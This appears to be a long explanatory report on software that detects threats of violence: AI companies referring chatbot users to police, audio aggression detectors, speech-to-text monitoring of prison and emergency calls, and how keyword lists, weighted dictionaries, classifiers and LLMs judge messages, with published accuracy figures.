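| OpenAI, April 2026 | It notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility |

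The test still includes the words "imminent" and "credible", but reviewers now need less evidence to apply them. Someone who writes for days about shooting people without mentioning a place or a date could fail the old test but meet the new one. A novelist or a frightened teenager might write the same way, and reviewers now have to tell these people apart with fewer fixed criteria.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. If the criteria did change several months before her letter of 26 February, the looser version was probably in force before the attack. She didn't mention any search through the accounts OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria.

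OpenAI promised Canada that it would keep revising the criteria with the government and outside experts, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to direct distressed users to local services, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. It gave no deadlines for these commitments.

By April 2026 OpenAI was describing a longer review process. Its automated tools include classifiers, lists of blocked terms and reasoning models (LLMs that work through a problem before answering). A trained reviewer then considers the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case or send it for closer examination, and the company can ban the user. A small number of cases go to a more detailed investigation, where investigators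 rate the risk against set criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The wider conversation gives reviewers much more context than a single post would, but it still contains only what the user chose to type. Reviewers can't check whether the user owns a gun or has ever met the person they write about, which is largely why the company needs the police.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

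OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). That is a rate of more than 800 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many led to arrests or charges.

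A looser test should increase referrals even if the number of dangerous users stays the same. Growth in ChatGPT's use or greater caution among staff after Tumbler Ridge would have the same effect. A rise in referrals is therefore weak evidence that the company has become better at finding dangerous people.

The count also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose that OpenAI referred exactly 200 people. The precision of its referrals would be 75% if 150 of them were preparing an attack and 5% if only 10 were, but the company would have announced the same total in either case. Calculating recall would also require the number of dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer, and the company may learn of such a person only after an attack.

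Data on outcomes would help in judging referrals, but they need careful interpretation. An arrest is evidence that the police took a referral seriously, but the person might never have attacked anyone. If officers visit someone and no violence follows, the visit may have prevented it or there may never have been a danger. Useful figures would at least separate cases that police closed at once from those in which they found a weapon, a named victim or other preparations.

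OpenAI stated that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of talking to ChatGPT over two months about how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

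His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators read only half of the conversation, much as the High Court did in Chambers's case, and couldn't tell whether a violent sentence was the man's own idea or an answer to something the chatbot had suggested. The accusation may still be true, but a disputed case is weak evidence for a general claim about disrupted plots.

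OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but according to Rijo it has not listed the measures it will include.

### Two referrals in Florida

One of OpenAI's referrals ended in a guilty plea. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed her hobbies and the places she often went, and described waiting for her in a sports centre car park, shooting her if she rejected him, and then killing himself. He also said he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. OpenAI's system detected the conversations, and the company reviewed them and told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. The man lost his job after his arrest. A court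 sentenced him to eight years' probation, including two years with an electronic monitor, according to the South Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

The plea is good evidence that the referral concerned a real crime. It doesn't establish that he would have carried out the killing, and his lawyer said he owned no guns. He had a named victim, a place and a deadline, so the referral would probably have met even OpenAI's older test. This case therefore can't show whether the looser test finds dangerous people the old one would have missed.

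Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, referred another Florida user to the police in 2026. The woman had allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation and an employee read it. The company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. Prosecutors have charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony in Florida. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Wilkins (2026) adds in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she seemed not to know employees could read what she wrote.

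Her beliefs about who would read her words could matter in court, because under *Counterman v. Colorado* the state must prove that she was at least reckless about whether others would take them as threats. Counterman wrote to the woman he frightened, but someone who thinks that only a machine will read her words can argue that she never considered another person's reaction. Even if that defence succeeded, it wouldn't settle whether Anthropic was right to call the police. A company trying to prevent a shooting has to ask whether the user is dangerous, and even a diary can truthfully record what someone intends to do.

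### Privacy and the duty to warn

The case for more referrals has a precedent in the law on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lawyers often call this a duty to warn. The argument for a similar duty for chatbot companies is strongest once an employee has read the conversation. When OpenAI's staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account, they had already intruded on the user's privacy, and they thought the content serious enough for a ban. Telling the police would have intruded further, but banning her protected only the company's service.

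The comparison with therapists is imperfect. A therapist has professional training and has usually spent hours with the patient, while a company's reviewer has a transcript from a stranger. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, so even a very small error rate could send officers to many homes where nobody was in danger.

Defenders of privacy also argue that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. OpenAI used this argument in August 2025, when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Users who expect to be reported may stop talking about violent thoughts, even if a calm reply might have helped them. A person seriously planning an attack can switch to another chatbot, or to a model on their own computer, where no company reads the conversation.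 If careful users leave, referrals will increasingly concern people who are impulsive or who didn't know about the screening.

Pupils have less choice, because they need a school account to do their work. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Lurye that monitoring has "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives", including at home. Officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts as nonissues but credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats. Anne Costello, a school board member there, defended "the trade for the greater good". A parent in another monitored district said she would be upset if her daughter's private information got out, but added, "I would like to avoid a school shooting or suicide."

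Companies can also alert someone other than the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, if they have linked their own account to the teenager's. In April it announced plans to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. Someone who knows the user can often tell a joke from a plan better than a reviewer can, and can search the user's bedroom without a warrant. But a relative may not know what to do next, and in the Brazilian case the alleged target was a member of the man's family.

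## Detecting aggression and threats in microphones and recorded calls

Software can search for spoken threats in two ways. Some programs judge how a voice sounds and ignore the words; they mostly work through microphones in buildings and public places. Others turn speech into text, then search or classify the text as if someone had typed it. This is the usual method for phone calls.

### How an aggression detector works

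Sound Intelligence, a Dutch company, makes software that raises an alarm when it detects an aggressive voice. Louroe Electronics, a Californian company, sells microphones with the software installed. In 2019 hundreds of schools, health care facilities, banks, shops and prisons had the detector, including more than 100 sites in the United States, according to a ProPublica investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Louroe also marketed it to police. A writer for the ACLU saw it offered at a law enforcement conference in Philadelphia as a system for listening in public areas.

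*Methodology*, Kao and Gillum's account of testing the device for ProPublica, describes how it works. The software converts incoming sound into a set of measurements dozens of times a second. Sound Intelligence trained a classifier on short stretches of sound that it had labelled aggressive or not, and the classifier scores each new stretch from 0 to 1. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, the device raises an alarm. High pitch and a rough, strained tone tend to raise the score. Loudness isn't one of the measurements, because it depends on how far the speaker is from the microphone.

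The detector therefore won't respond to a threat made in a calm, quiet voice, but it can respond to harmless words spoken harshly. FlowingData (2019) quotes ProPublica's finding that the detector responded to a clip of the comedian Gilbert Gottfried asking, "Is it hot in here or am I crazy?"

A school that gets too many false alarms can require a higher score or a longer sound before the detector sends an alert, but the detector will then miss more aggression. The new setting doesn't change which kinds of sound the classifier treats as aggressive.

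### ProPublica's test in two high schools

Kao and Gillum bought one of Louroe's microphones and recorded 40 pupils aged 15 to 18 at schools in Queens, New York, and Westport, Connecticut. They put the equipment in the ceiling, following Sound Intelligence's guidance. Groups of pupils played games such as Pictionary for about two hours. The reporters saw no aggression, real or acted, so they counted all 565 detections, roughly one every 13 seconds, as false positives. Screams and shouts caused 402 of them, and most of the rest came from loud discussion, laughter and cheering.

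The reporters also recorded pairs of pupils as they acted out fear, frustration and anger from comic strips, sang, and tried to scream aggressively. Their laughs and coughs were spontaneous. Human listeners then judged which screams and shouts sounded convincingly aggressive.

| Sound | Clips | Clips that set off the detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 | 46% |
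| Other scream or shout | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Singing | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Cough | 11 | 4 | 36% |

The detector caught 46% of aggressive screams. It also responded to about a third of the screams that listeners did not find aggressive, so an alarm was weak evidence that anything was wrong. Ordinary speech set it off another 27 times, and in every case the speaker was a girl.

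The detector tended to miss some sounds, including high-pitched shrieks. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device might not process the higher frequencies, or that shrieks resembled the baby cries the company had labelled as non-aggressive in its training data. If the second explanation is right, training the software to ignore baby cries may have reduced false alarms but also caused it to miss shrieks from some frightened people.

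The test used acted screams, which may differ from real ones, and a room of teenagers playing games, which is unusually noisy. Kao and Gillum warned that their false-alarm rate was not representative of normal use, and they did not compare the detector with teachers' own ability to notice trouble. Sound Intelligence accepted that the detector was imperfect but called it a valuable early warning system when properly calibrated. The company may have retrained the software since 2019.

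Schools' experience gives the test some support. According to *Audio Surveillance Systems at Schools Appear To Confuse Laughter With Aggressive Behavior*, slamming locker doors set off the microphones at a Nevada school, and pupils loudly wishing friends a happy birthday set off a South Carolina system. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often these schools' alarms were correct.

Louroe said the detector didn't intrude on pupils' privacy, but pupils can hardly refuse to be heard in their own school, and passers-by can avoid a street microphone only if they know where it is. Consent became a more pressing issue in 2025, when reports emerged that Flock Safety, which supplies licence-plate cameras, planned to detect human distress with street microphones. It is unclear how far the company has taken the plan or whether any police force relies on it. Distress is probably harder to recognise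 than a gunshot, since people also scream for fun and at football matches, and the detector ProPublica tested struggled to tell such screams from fearful ones even indoors.

### From speech to text to a flag

To detect threats from what people say, software first transcribes the recording. A speech recognition program identifies the sounds and predicts the most probable sequence of words to match them. A keyword search or a text classifier then looks for threats in the transcript. If it flags a passage, an employee can read the transcript or listen to the recording.

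The classifier receives only the transcript, including any mistakes in it. The system also misses laughter and tone of voice unless it analyses the sound as well.

In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran recordings of 13 young British men with regional accents through a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition program, and compared the output with their own corrected transcripts. About 10% of the content was wrong. Most of the errors were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 88.5% of these substitutions changed the meaning.

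A single wrong word in a transcript can mislead a search for threats. In one of the researchers' examples, "gum" was transcribed as "gun", which would make a harmless conversation appear to mention a weapon. In another, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The program replaced or left out pronouns more often than any other kind of word, and a wrong pronoun can make a speaker who is reporting someone else's threat appear to be making one.

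The transcription program skipped one stretch of 11 seconds, or about 50 words. Omissions like this cause false negatives, because a classifier cannot flag a threat that isn't in the transcript. The program also inserted guesses for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out themselves.

Suppose one word in ten is transcribed incorrectly and the errors fall at random. An eight-word threat would then have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of reaching the classifier with every word correct. A good classifier may still recognise a threat with one wrong word, but a search for an exact phrase will fail if the error falls within that phrase.

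Human review catches only some of these errors. Harrington and colleagues judged that just over a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like the original words. A reviewer who only reads the transcript has little reason to doubt these. Listening to the recording is an imperfect check, because people who have already read a transcript tend to hear its words.

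These results came from one speaker at a time in a quiet room, wearing a microphone at the neck. Phone calls from a crowded jail are likely to be harder. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found that general-purpose speech recognition programs had the most trouble with digits and police code words, such as "robert" for the night shift. Errors were also somewhat more common when the sound was poor. Further training on police recordings reduced both problems, so a program's accuracy on ordinary speech poorly predicts its accuracy in a specialised setting.

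### Prison and jail calls

American jails and prisons were early customers for this method. Suffolk County, New York, began testing Verus, a system from LEO Technologies that combines keyword searches with Amazon's speech-to-text software, in 2019. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the sheriff had asked the federal government for $700,000, calling the system a key tool against gangs and violent crime, but the jail went on to scan calls about a much wider range of subjects. It scanned up to 600,000 minutes a month, which would take about 60 people listening full time.

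LEO sends investigators to the prisons it serves to collect local slang for its search terms. In one Suffolk County call the system flagged, a prisoner said of the judge and prosecutor in his case, "I'm killing them all when I get out." ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls* quotes this from a partial transcript that LEO gave to ABC News. The case for monitoring is strongest with calls like this one, which contain explicit threats against identifiable people. But LEO chose the example, and one success doesn't show how many harmless calls staff had to review to find it.

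The same search can also flag a speaker who is reporting someone else's threat. In a pamphlet from the Covid-19 pandemic, LEO Technologies described an alert in Alabama for the words "kill him". The prisoner on the line was afraid of the virus and was describing other prisoners' plans to kill anyone who caught it. Staff had good reason to want that information, but a system that assigned a risk score to the caller could have marked him as dangerous.

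Jails can also search recorded calls for purposes unrelated to violence. In spring 2020 Verus flagged thousands of calls for words such as "cough" and "infection", according to BusinessLIVE's *AI is just a phone call away in US prisons* (2021). Prison authorities in Calhoun County, Alabama, used it to find calls in which prisoners vouched for the jail's cleanliness.

The federal prison system has since adopted Verus. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* describes plans to transcribe, translate, search and analyse prisoners' communications for signs of gang activity, smuggling, suicide risk and other dangers. The bureau had asked companies in 2025 for technology that could also score communications by risk. LEO says that more than 250 facilities use Verus and that it has processed over 4.2 billion minutes of communications,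 but these figures do not measure its accuracy.

Securus Technologies, a prison phone company, began building its own AI models to monitor prisoners' calls in 2023, and trained one on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a year-long pilot of a broader model at locations the company won't name. The software flags suspicious conversations, and human agents decide whether to act. Kevin Elder, the company's president, said it could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". That is a much more ambitious claim than finding threatening words, and outsiders can't check it while the pilot sites are secret.

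Local jails are still adopting AI call monitoring. WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reported that the sheriff in New Orleans signed a contract with Bancroft Global in August 2026 for AI to listen to prisoners' calls. Her main stated reasons are to learn about criminal networks and find deputies who smuggle contraband, rather than to detect threats.

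### What prisoners and their families agree to

When a prisoner makes or receives a call, the phone system tells both people that it is recorded and monitored, according to a statement by LEO Technologies. The announcement gives notice, but it is weaker as consent, because the phone is often a prisoner's only way to talk to their family, and staying on a recorded call doesn't mean agreeing that a company may train software on it. Bianca Tylek of Worth Rises, a prison rights group, complained that Securus wasn't paying prisoners for their data but was "actually charging them while collecting their data".

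The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone charges, has made it easier for companies to pass on the cost. Its *Incarcerated People's Communication Services* (2025) set new price caps that factor in all the companies' reported spending on safety and security, including call monitoring and voice biometrics, which identify people by their voices. That spending came to $569.9 million, about a third of their total reported costs. Companies had to comply with the new rules from April 2026. The FCC argued that some jails had given up security tools or stopped offering calls under its stricter 2024 rules. A federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 rules in October 2026, but UCC Media Justice, which campaigns for cheaper prison calls, acknowledged that the FCC had largely repealed them by then.

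Monitoring companies are also starting to track who is speaking. LEO once defended Verus by saying that it was not a biometric tool and processed only the words of a call. In July 2026 the company launched Verus Voice AI, which compares voices to catch prisoners who use someone else's phone code. According to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), qualified staff must review its findings before anyone acts on them. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the product page invited agencies to upload any voice sample and search for it "across all conversations". Such a search could find a prisoner's mother or lawyer as easily as another prisoner.

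ICE, the US immigration agency, is considering a similar system for the people it detains. It would build voice profiles from calls the agency has already recorded, including the voices of people outside detention, who could not have known about the plan when they answered the phone. Manríquez (2026) reported in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that when a potential contractor asked how long the profiles would be kept, the agency replied that it had not yet specified a period.

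### Emergency calls

People who call the emergency services are usually describing someone else's violence, so software for these calls looks for signs that the caller is in danger. The simplest tools highlight words during the call. Prepared, a product of the police equipment company Axon, highlights terms such as "gunshot" and "unconscious" for the call-taker, according to a promotional article in Police1.

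Humberside Police in northern England tried a more elaborate system for three months in 2023. Untrite, a British start-up, had trained it on two years of domestic abuse calls, DESIblitz reported. The BBC's *Should AI play an ever-growing role in tackling crime?* gives the example of a woman whose ex-husband is trying to break into her house. The software transcribes her call, and when she gives his name and date of birth, it retrieves his police record, which shows he has a gun licence.

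In this example the sign of danger comes from a database, and the software only has to transcribe the man's details correctly. Speech recognition often gets names and digits wrong, and an error could bring up the wrong man's record or none at all. The Police Digital Service, which helped fund the trial, said it showed the potential for a significant step forward in handling calls, according to UKAuthority's *Humberside Police tests AI for domestic abuse calls*. That assessment does not measure how often the software judged the risk correctly.

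In March 2026, West Yorkshire Police began using a different tool, which analyses calls only after they end. PublicTechnology's *West Yorkshire Police deploys live AI analysis of 999 calls* (2026) now carries a correction to its headline on this point. The force receives almost 450,000 emergency calls and 700,000 non-emergency calls a year. The tool transcribes and summarises each call, sorts it by topic, and checks for signs of vulnerability that the operator may not have noted, which could prompt a later visit to someone at risk.

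During the pilot, the software identified 21% more calls with signs of "hidden vulnerability" than staff had recorded, according to *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* (2026) by the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which helped develop the tool. The additional calls may be ones that busy operators overlooked, or they may be false positives. The software may also have missed some of the calls that staff recorded. To find out, someone would have to listen to a sample of the calls, including ones that neither the staff nor the software had marked.

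Emergency callers have even less choice than prisoners' relatives, who can hang up. West Yorkshire Police already recorded all its calls, but it now also analyses them, including for patterns among people who call repeatedly. A woman who has called many times about a violent partner may be safer if the police can see that pattern, but she can't realistically refuse consent while he is at the door.

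## How software decides that a message is threatening

Software that screens posts, chats or transcribed calls for threats uses keyword lists, weighted dictionaries, trained classifiers or LLMs. Many products combine several of these.

One pupil might write to another, "Just wait. Tomorrow I am going to finish you off." The wording is threatening, though it contains no obvious word such as "kill" or "gun". If the pupil adds "at chess", the message becomes a boast. Good software would flag only the first version.

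### Keyword lists

With a keyword list, the software compares each word of the message with the list and returns a yes or a no. A list containing "kill", "shoot", "stab" and "bomb" matches nothing in the pupil's message, so the software misses the threat. If the operator adds "finish", the software catches the threat but also flags harmless messages such as "I have to finish my essay".

Oostdijk and van Halteren (2013), in *N-Gram-Based Recognition of Threatening Tweets*, faced the same problem in Dutch, where the verb "afmaken" can mean finishing homework or finishing someone off. They wrote 3,129 word patterns that suggest a threat, such as the Dutch for "I murder", and 13,061 that cancel a match. The word for "attack" counts as threatening, but not in "heart attack" or in a tweet that also mentions a goal or a midfield. A similar rule could cancel "finish you off" in a message about chess,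 if the person writing the rules anticipated such messages.

The researchers ran these patterns and a trained classifier on 1 million random tweets. They then read all 15,312 tweets that either system had flagged and judged 1,134 of them to be threats. The patterns had found 80% of these threats, but only 12% of the tweets they flagged were threats. The true percentage of threats found was probably lower, since nobody read the tweets that neither system had flagged. The cancelling patterns prevented 1,569 false positives, but about 6,600 remained.

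### Weighted dictionaries

A weighted dictionary gives each word a number for how strongly it suggests a theme. *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020) describes how one was built. The researchers asked 21 specialists in threat assessment what they look for in a text, and drew up 22 categories from the answers, including murder, weaponry, loneliness and deadline. Thirteen PhD students suggested words for each category, and software added synonyms and related words. Then 2,318 online participants rated how well words fitted their categories, from 0 to 10. The finished dictionary has 20,502 entries.

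The software looks up each word of a message and averages the ratings in each category. Suppose the participants rated "tomorrow" 6 for deadline, and rated "finish" 5 for deadline and 2 for murder. If no other word matched, the pupil's message would score 5.5 for deadline and 2 for murder. A simpler version keeps only words with a rating of 7 or more and reports what share of the message they make up. That version would give the pupil's message zero in both categories.

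The output is a set of 22 scores, and a person or another program has to decide which combinations are worrying. The typical failure occurs because the scores don't take word order into account. "Tomorrow you are going to finish me off" would get the same scores as the threat, although its writer is the one in danger.

Van der Vegt and colleagues tested the dictionary on 4,572 excerpts from manifestos by lone terrorists and 680,792 ordinary blog and forum posts. They trained a classifier on its scores combined with those of an older dictionary. The classifier recognised 98% of the manifesto excerpts, but only 43% of the texts it flagged came from manifestos. When the comparison posts came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, that share fell to 20%.

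The dictionary also worked poorly on new material. Van der Vegt and colleagues trained classifiers on manifestos and blogs, then tested them on separating 500 Stormfront posts from 500 neutral forum posts. Accuracy was between 51% and 55%, little better than chance. The researchers concluded that the dictionary could help people understand a set of texts but was "not yet suitable for prediction of real-life outcomes".

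### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A trained classifier gets its weights from examples. People label messages as threats or as harmless, and a training program adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, adds up the weights of the words and phrases in a message:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is 1 if the message contains a particular word or phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that word or phrase. The starting value b is usually negative when most training messages are harmless. A second formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

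score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With invented weights, the calculation for the pupil's message looks like this:

| Part of the calculation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 |
| "just wait" | +1.6 |
| "tomorrow" | +0.5 |
| "going to" | +0.7 |
| "finish you" | +3.1 |
| Total (z) | 1.9 |

The score is 0.87, so software with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the message. If the pupil had written "finish my essay" instead, the message would lose 3.1 points and score 0.23. Adding "at chess" doesn't change the score unless the training examples included enough harmless messages about chess to give the word a negative weight. Simple trained classifiers typically fail by giving a high score to a threatening phrase in a harmless setting that their training examples didn't cover.

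In *Threat detection in online discussions*, Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues (2016) tested classifiers on comments from eight YouTube videos about subjects such as immigration and jihad. Annotators had marked 1,384 of 28,643 sentences as threats or support for threats. On 5,685 sentences set aside for testing, the best classifier had a precision of 75% and a recall of 64%. Some of its false positives were harmless sentences that contained several violent words. Adding grammatical analysis did not improve on using single words and short phrases alone.

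The weights can also reflect accidents in the training data. Oostdijk and van Halteren compared their hand-written patterns with a classifier they had trained on threats from a website that collected them. The classifier used 337,084 words and phrases, including the Dutch for "the" and "and". It found 90% of later threats from the same website, but at most 56% of those among the random tweets. The hand-written patterns' detection rate fell only from 85% to 80%. The website's visitors had picked out striking threats, often against well-known people or schools, whereas most threats in the random tweets came from quarrels between private individuals.

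Some classifiers use word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on the words that usually appear near a given word. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the classifier can respond to a word that never appeared in its training examples. In *Themes of Revenge* (2022), Neuman, Erez and colleagues used word vectors to measure how close a text's 100 most distinctive words were to words linked with revenge, humiliation and loneliness. They mixed 83 vengeful texts with the writings of 4,829 ordinary bloggers. The most precise classifier found about 56 of the vengeful texts (67% recall) and wrongly flagged roughly as many bloggers (49% precision).

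That is much better than picking texts at random, since fewer than 2% of them were vengeful. But the researchers took many of the vengeful texts from forums where people tell stories of revenge. The classifier may partly have detected that kind of storytelling, and a story about getting even with a former boss is not necessarily a threat.

Developers can also train an LLM on labelled messages. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained three small LLMs this way and compared them with older methods. Of their 915 threats, 606 came from a collection of sentences that people had written to fool hate speech software. In their most unbalanced tests, they added 10,000 harmless texts from either that collection or a separate set of social media comments.

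The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Harmless texts from the same collection | Harmless texts from social media comments |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 32 | 60 |
| BERT, an older language model | 25 | 46 |
| Gemma | 57 | 83 |
| Mistral | 84 | 90 |
| Llama-2 | 90 | 89 |

The two best LLMs clearly beat the older methods. Four of the five methods did better when the harmless texts came from a different source than the threatening ones, which suggests that they had partly learned to tell the two sources apart. Even the weakest method sorted more than 91% of the texts correctly, but labeling every text harmless would have achieved about the same.

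### LLMs that follow written instructions

An operator can also instruct an LLM in words, without any labelled examples. The input is the message and an instruction such as "Answer 'threat' if the writer says they will hurt someone. Otherwise answer 'safe'." The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software accepts only "threat" or "safe" as the answer. The software can also use the probability of "threat" as a score.

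A current LLM would very probably label the pupil's message a threat, then label it safe once the pupil mentions chess. Nobody has to write a rule about chess, because the model has learned how people talk about games from a vast amount of text. The typical failure is that the answer can change with the model or the wording of the instruction.

*Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online* (Kwon and Kim, 2024) tested three LLMs on post titles from DC Inside, a large Korean forum. A series of stabbings in South Korea in 2023 had set off a wave of online threats. The researchers took 20 threatening titles from a list on a public wiki and 500 harmless titles from the forum's popular posts. In each trial, they gave the models 10 threatening and 40 harmless titles, one at a time and in random order.

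GPT-4 correctly classified every threat and 97.9% of the harmless titles. GPT-3.5 correctly classified 99.2% of the threats but only 81.5% of the harmless titles. It still passed the researchers' statistical test of accuracy, so that test was very lenient.

GPT-4's perfect result on threats is limited evidence of its accuracy, because a system that misses one threat in ten would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. Repeating the trials with the same 20 titles doesn't make the sample larger. Most of the threats the researchers printed were also explicit, naming a station or an airport and often a time. The instruction defined a public threat as advance notice of terror in a public place, so a model following it should label the pupil's message "safe", because the message threatens one person in private.

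Models have since improved a great deal but still have trouble with real posts. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested how well two commercial LLMs, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, detect hate speech, which includes some threats, in four sets of English texts. They also tested cheaper "decision models", which answer a written question by choosing from a fixed list of answers. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for the rest.

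| Texts | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written to test particular skills | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Sentences written to fool classifiers | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| Posts from Twitter and Gab | 78 | 68 | 74 |
| Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 68 | 69 | 80 |

GPT-6 Sol did very well on sentences researchers had invented but much worse on real posts. GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful posts from Twitter and Gab, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were labeled hateful. Part of the gap may come from debatable labels. Either way, a supplier who quotes only results on invented sentences gives a customer little idea of how well the software will work on real messages.

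Older classifiers transferred even less well from one data set to another. One scored at least 80 on comments like those it had trained on, but 27 on the sentences written to test particular skills.

Cost also affects which method an operator chooses. In this test, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 texts, while Jev, the best decision model on three of the four sets, cost about 3 cents. Screening the billion posts a day that Social Sentinel said it checked would cost about $1.2 million a day with GPT-6 Sol and $33,000 with Jev. An operator can save money by running a cheap model on every message and passing only the doubtful ones to an expensive model. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with another cheap model, and it improved the scores on all three sets they examined. But if the cheap model classifies a threat as harmless with high confidence, the expensive model never receives it.

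### How the instruction changes the answer

In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, giving an LLM a precise definition did not consistently make it more accurate. They ran the decision models, and another small model built to apply written policies, with and without the definition belonging to each set of texts. The definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts. Of 28 comparisons across all the models, 8 showed a clear improvement, 8 showed a clear decline, and 12 were inconclusive.

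The researchers also split the definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive. On three of the sets, this clearly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and clearly worsened them in 11. On the fourth set, one model's recall fell from 76% to 17% because a single wrong "no" was enough to clear a hateful text. The separate answers are still useful to a human reviewer because they record which question decided the verdict.

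Details unrelated to a message can change the software's verdict. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) told four small LLMs to answer as people of different Myers-Briggs personality types. One of them, Qwen2.5, reversed its verdict on 63% of the posts in a set of about 20,000 hateful or offensive ones when the researchers switched between two types that differ in only one of four traits. The posts were difficult and the model was small, so this figure is probably close to a worst case.

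Police software is unlikely to tell a model to adopt a personality type, but instructions often give the model a role. Kwon and Kim told their models to act as a moderator called Beda who "must be considerate to keep the public safe". That phrase could make a model more likely to answer "threat", and the researchers did not test the models without it. A supplier that rewrites its instruction should therefore test the product again, even if the model hasn't changed.

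### When models disagree about the same text

Two products can also give the same message very different scores. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built for the test from the name of a group, an insult and sometimes a call to action. For the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for the moderation service of the French AI company Mistral.

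Two systems can score a message differently and still reach the same verdict, because each has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's moderation service flagged sentences scoring above about 0.40, while Mistral's required about 0.63. A score of 0.5 was therefore high enough to be flagged by OpenAI's service but not by Mistral's. A school that changed supplier but kept its old threshold could start flagging different pupils even if what they wrote hadn't changed.

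Different thresholds don't explain all the disagreements. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Mistral's scores seem to have depended on the name of the group, and OpenAI's on what the sentence said about it. The test sentences were made from templates and are simpler than real posts. Companies have since replaced several of these models, so the exact figures are out of date.

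Newer models agree more often when they are given the same rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and found that they usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one model labelled a post as intolerance towards Christians, while another labelled it as rude because of its crude language. A police officer might treat intolerance as a possible hate crime but ignore rudeness.

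### Hate speech written by machines

People who want to abuse or threaten others can now have an LLM write the messages. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six LLMs, labelled them by hand and ran eight hate speech detectors on them. Perspective's F1 score was 88 on texts by GPT-3.5 but only 62 on texts by GPT-4. OpenAI's moderation service scored 66 on the GPT-4 texts.

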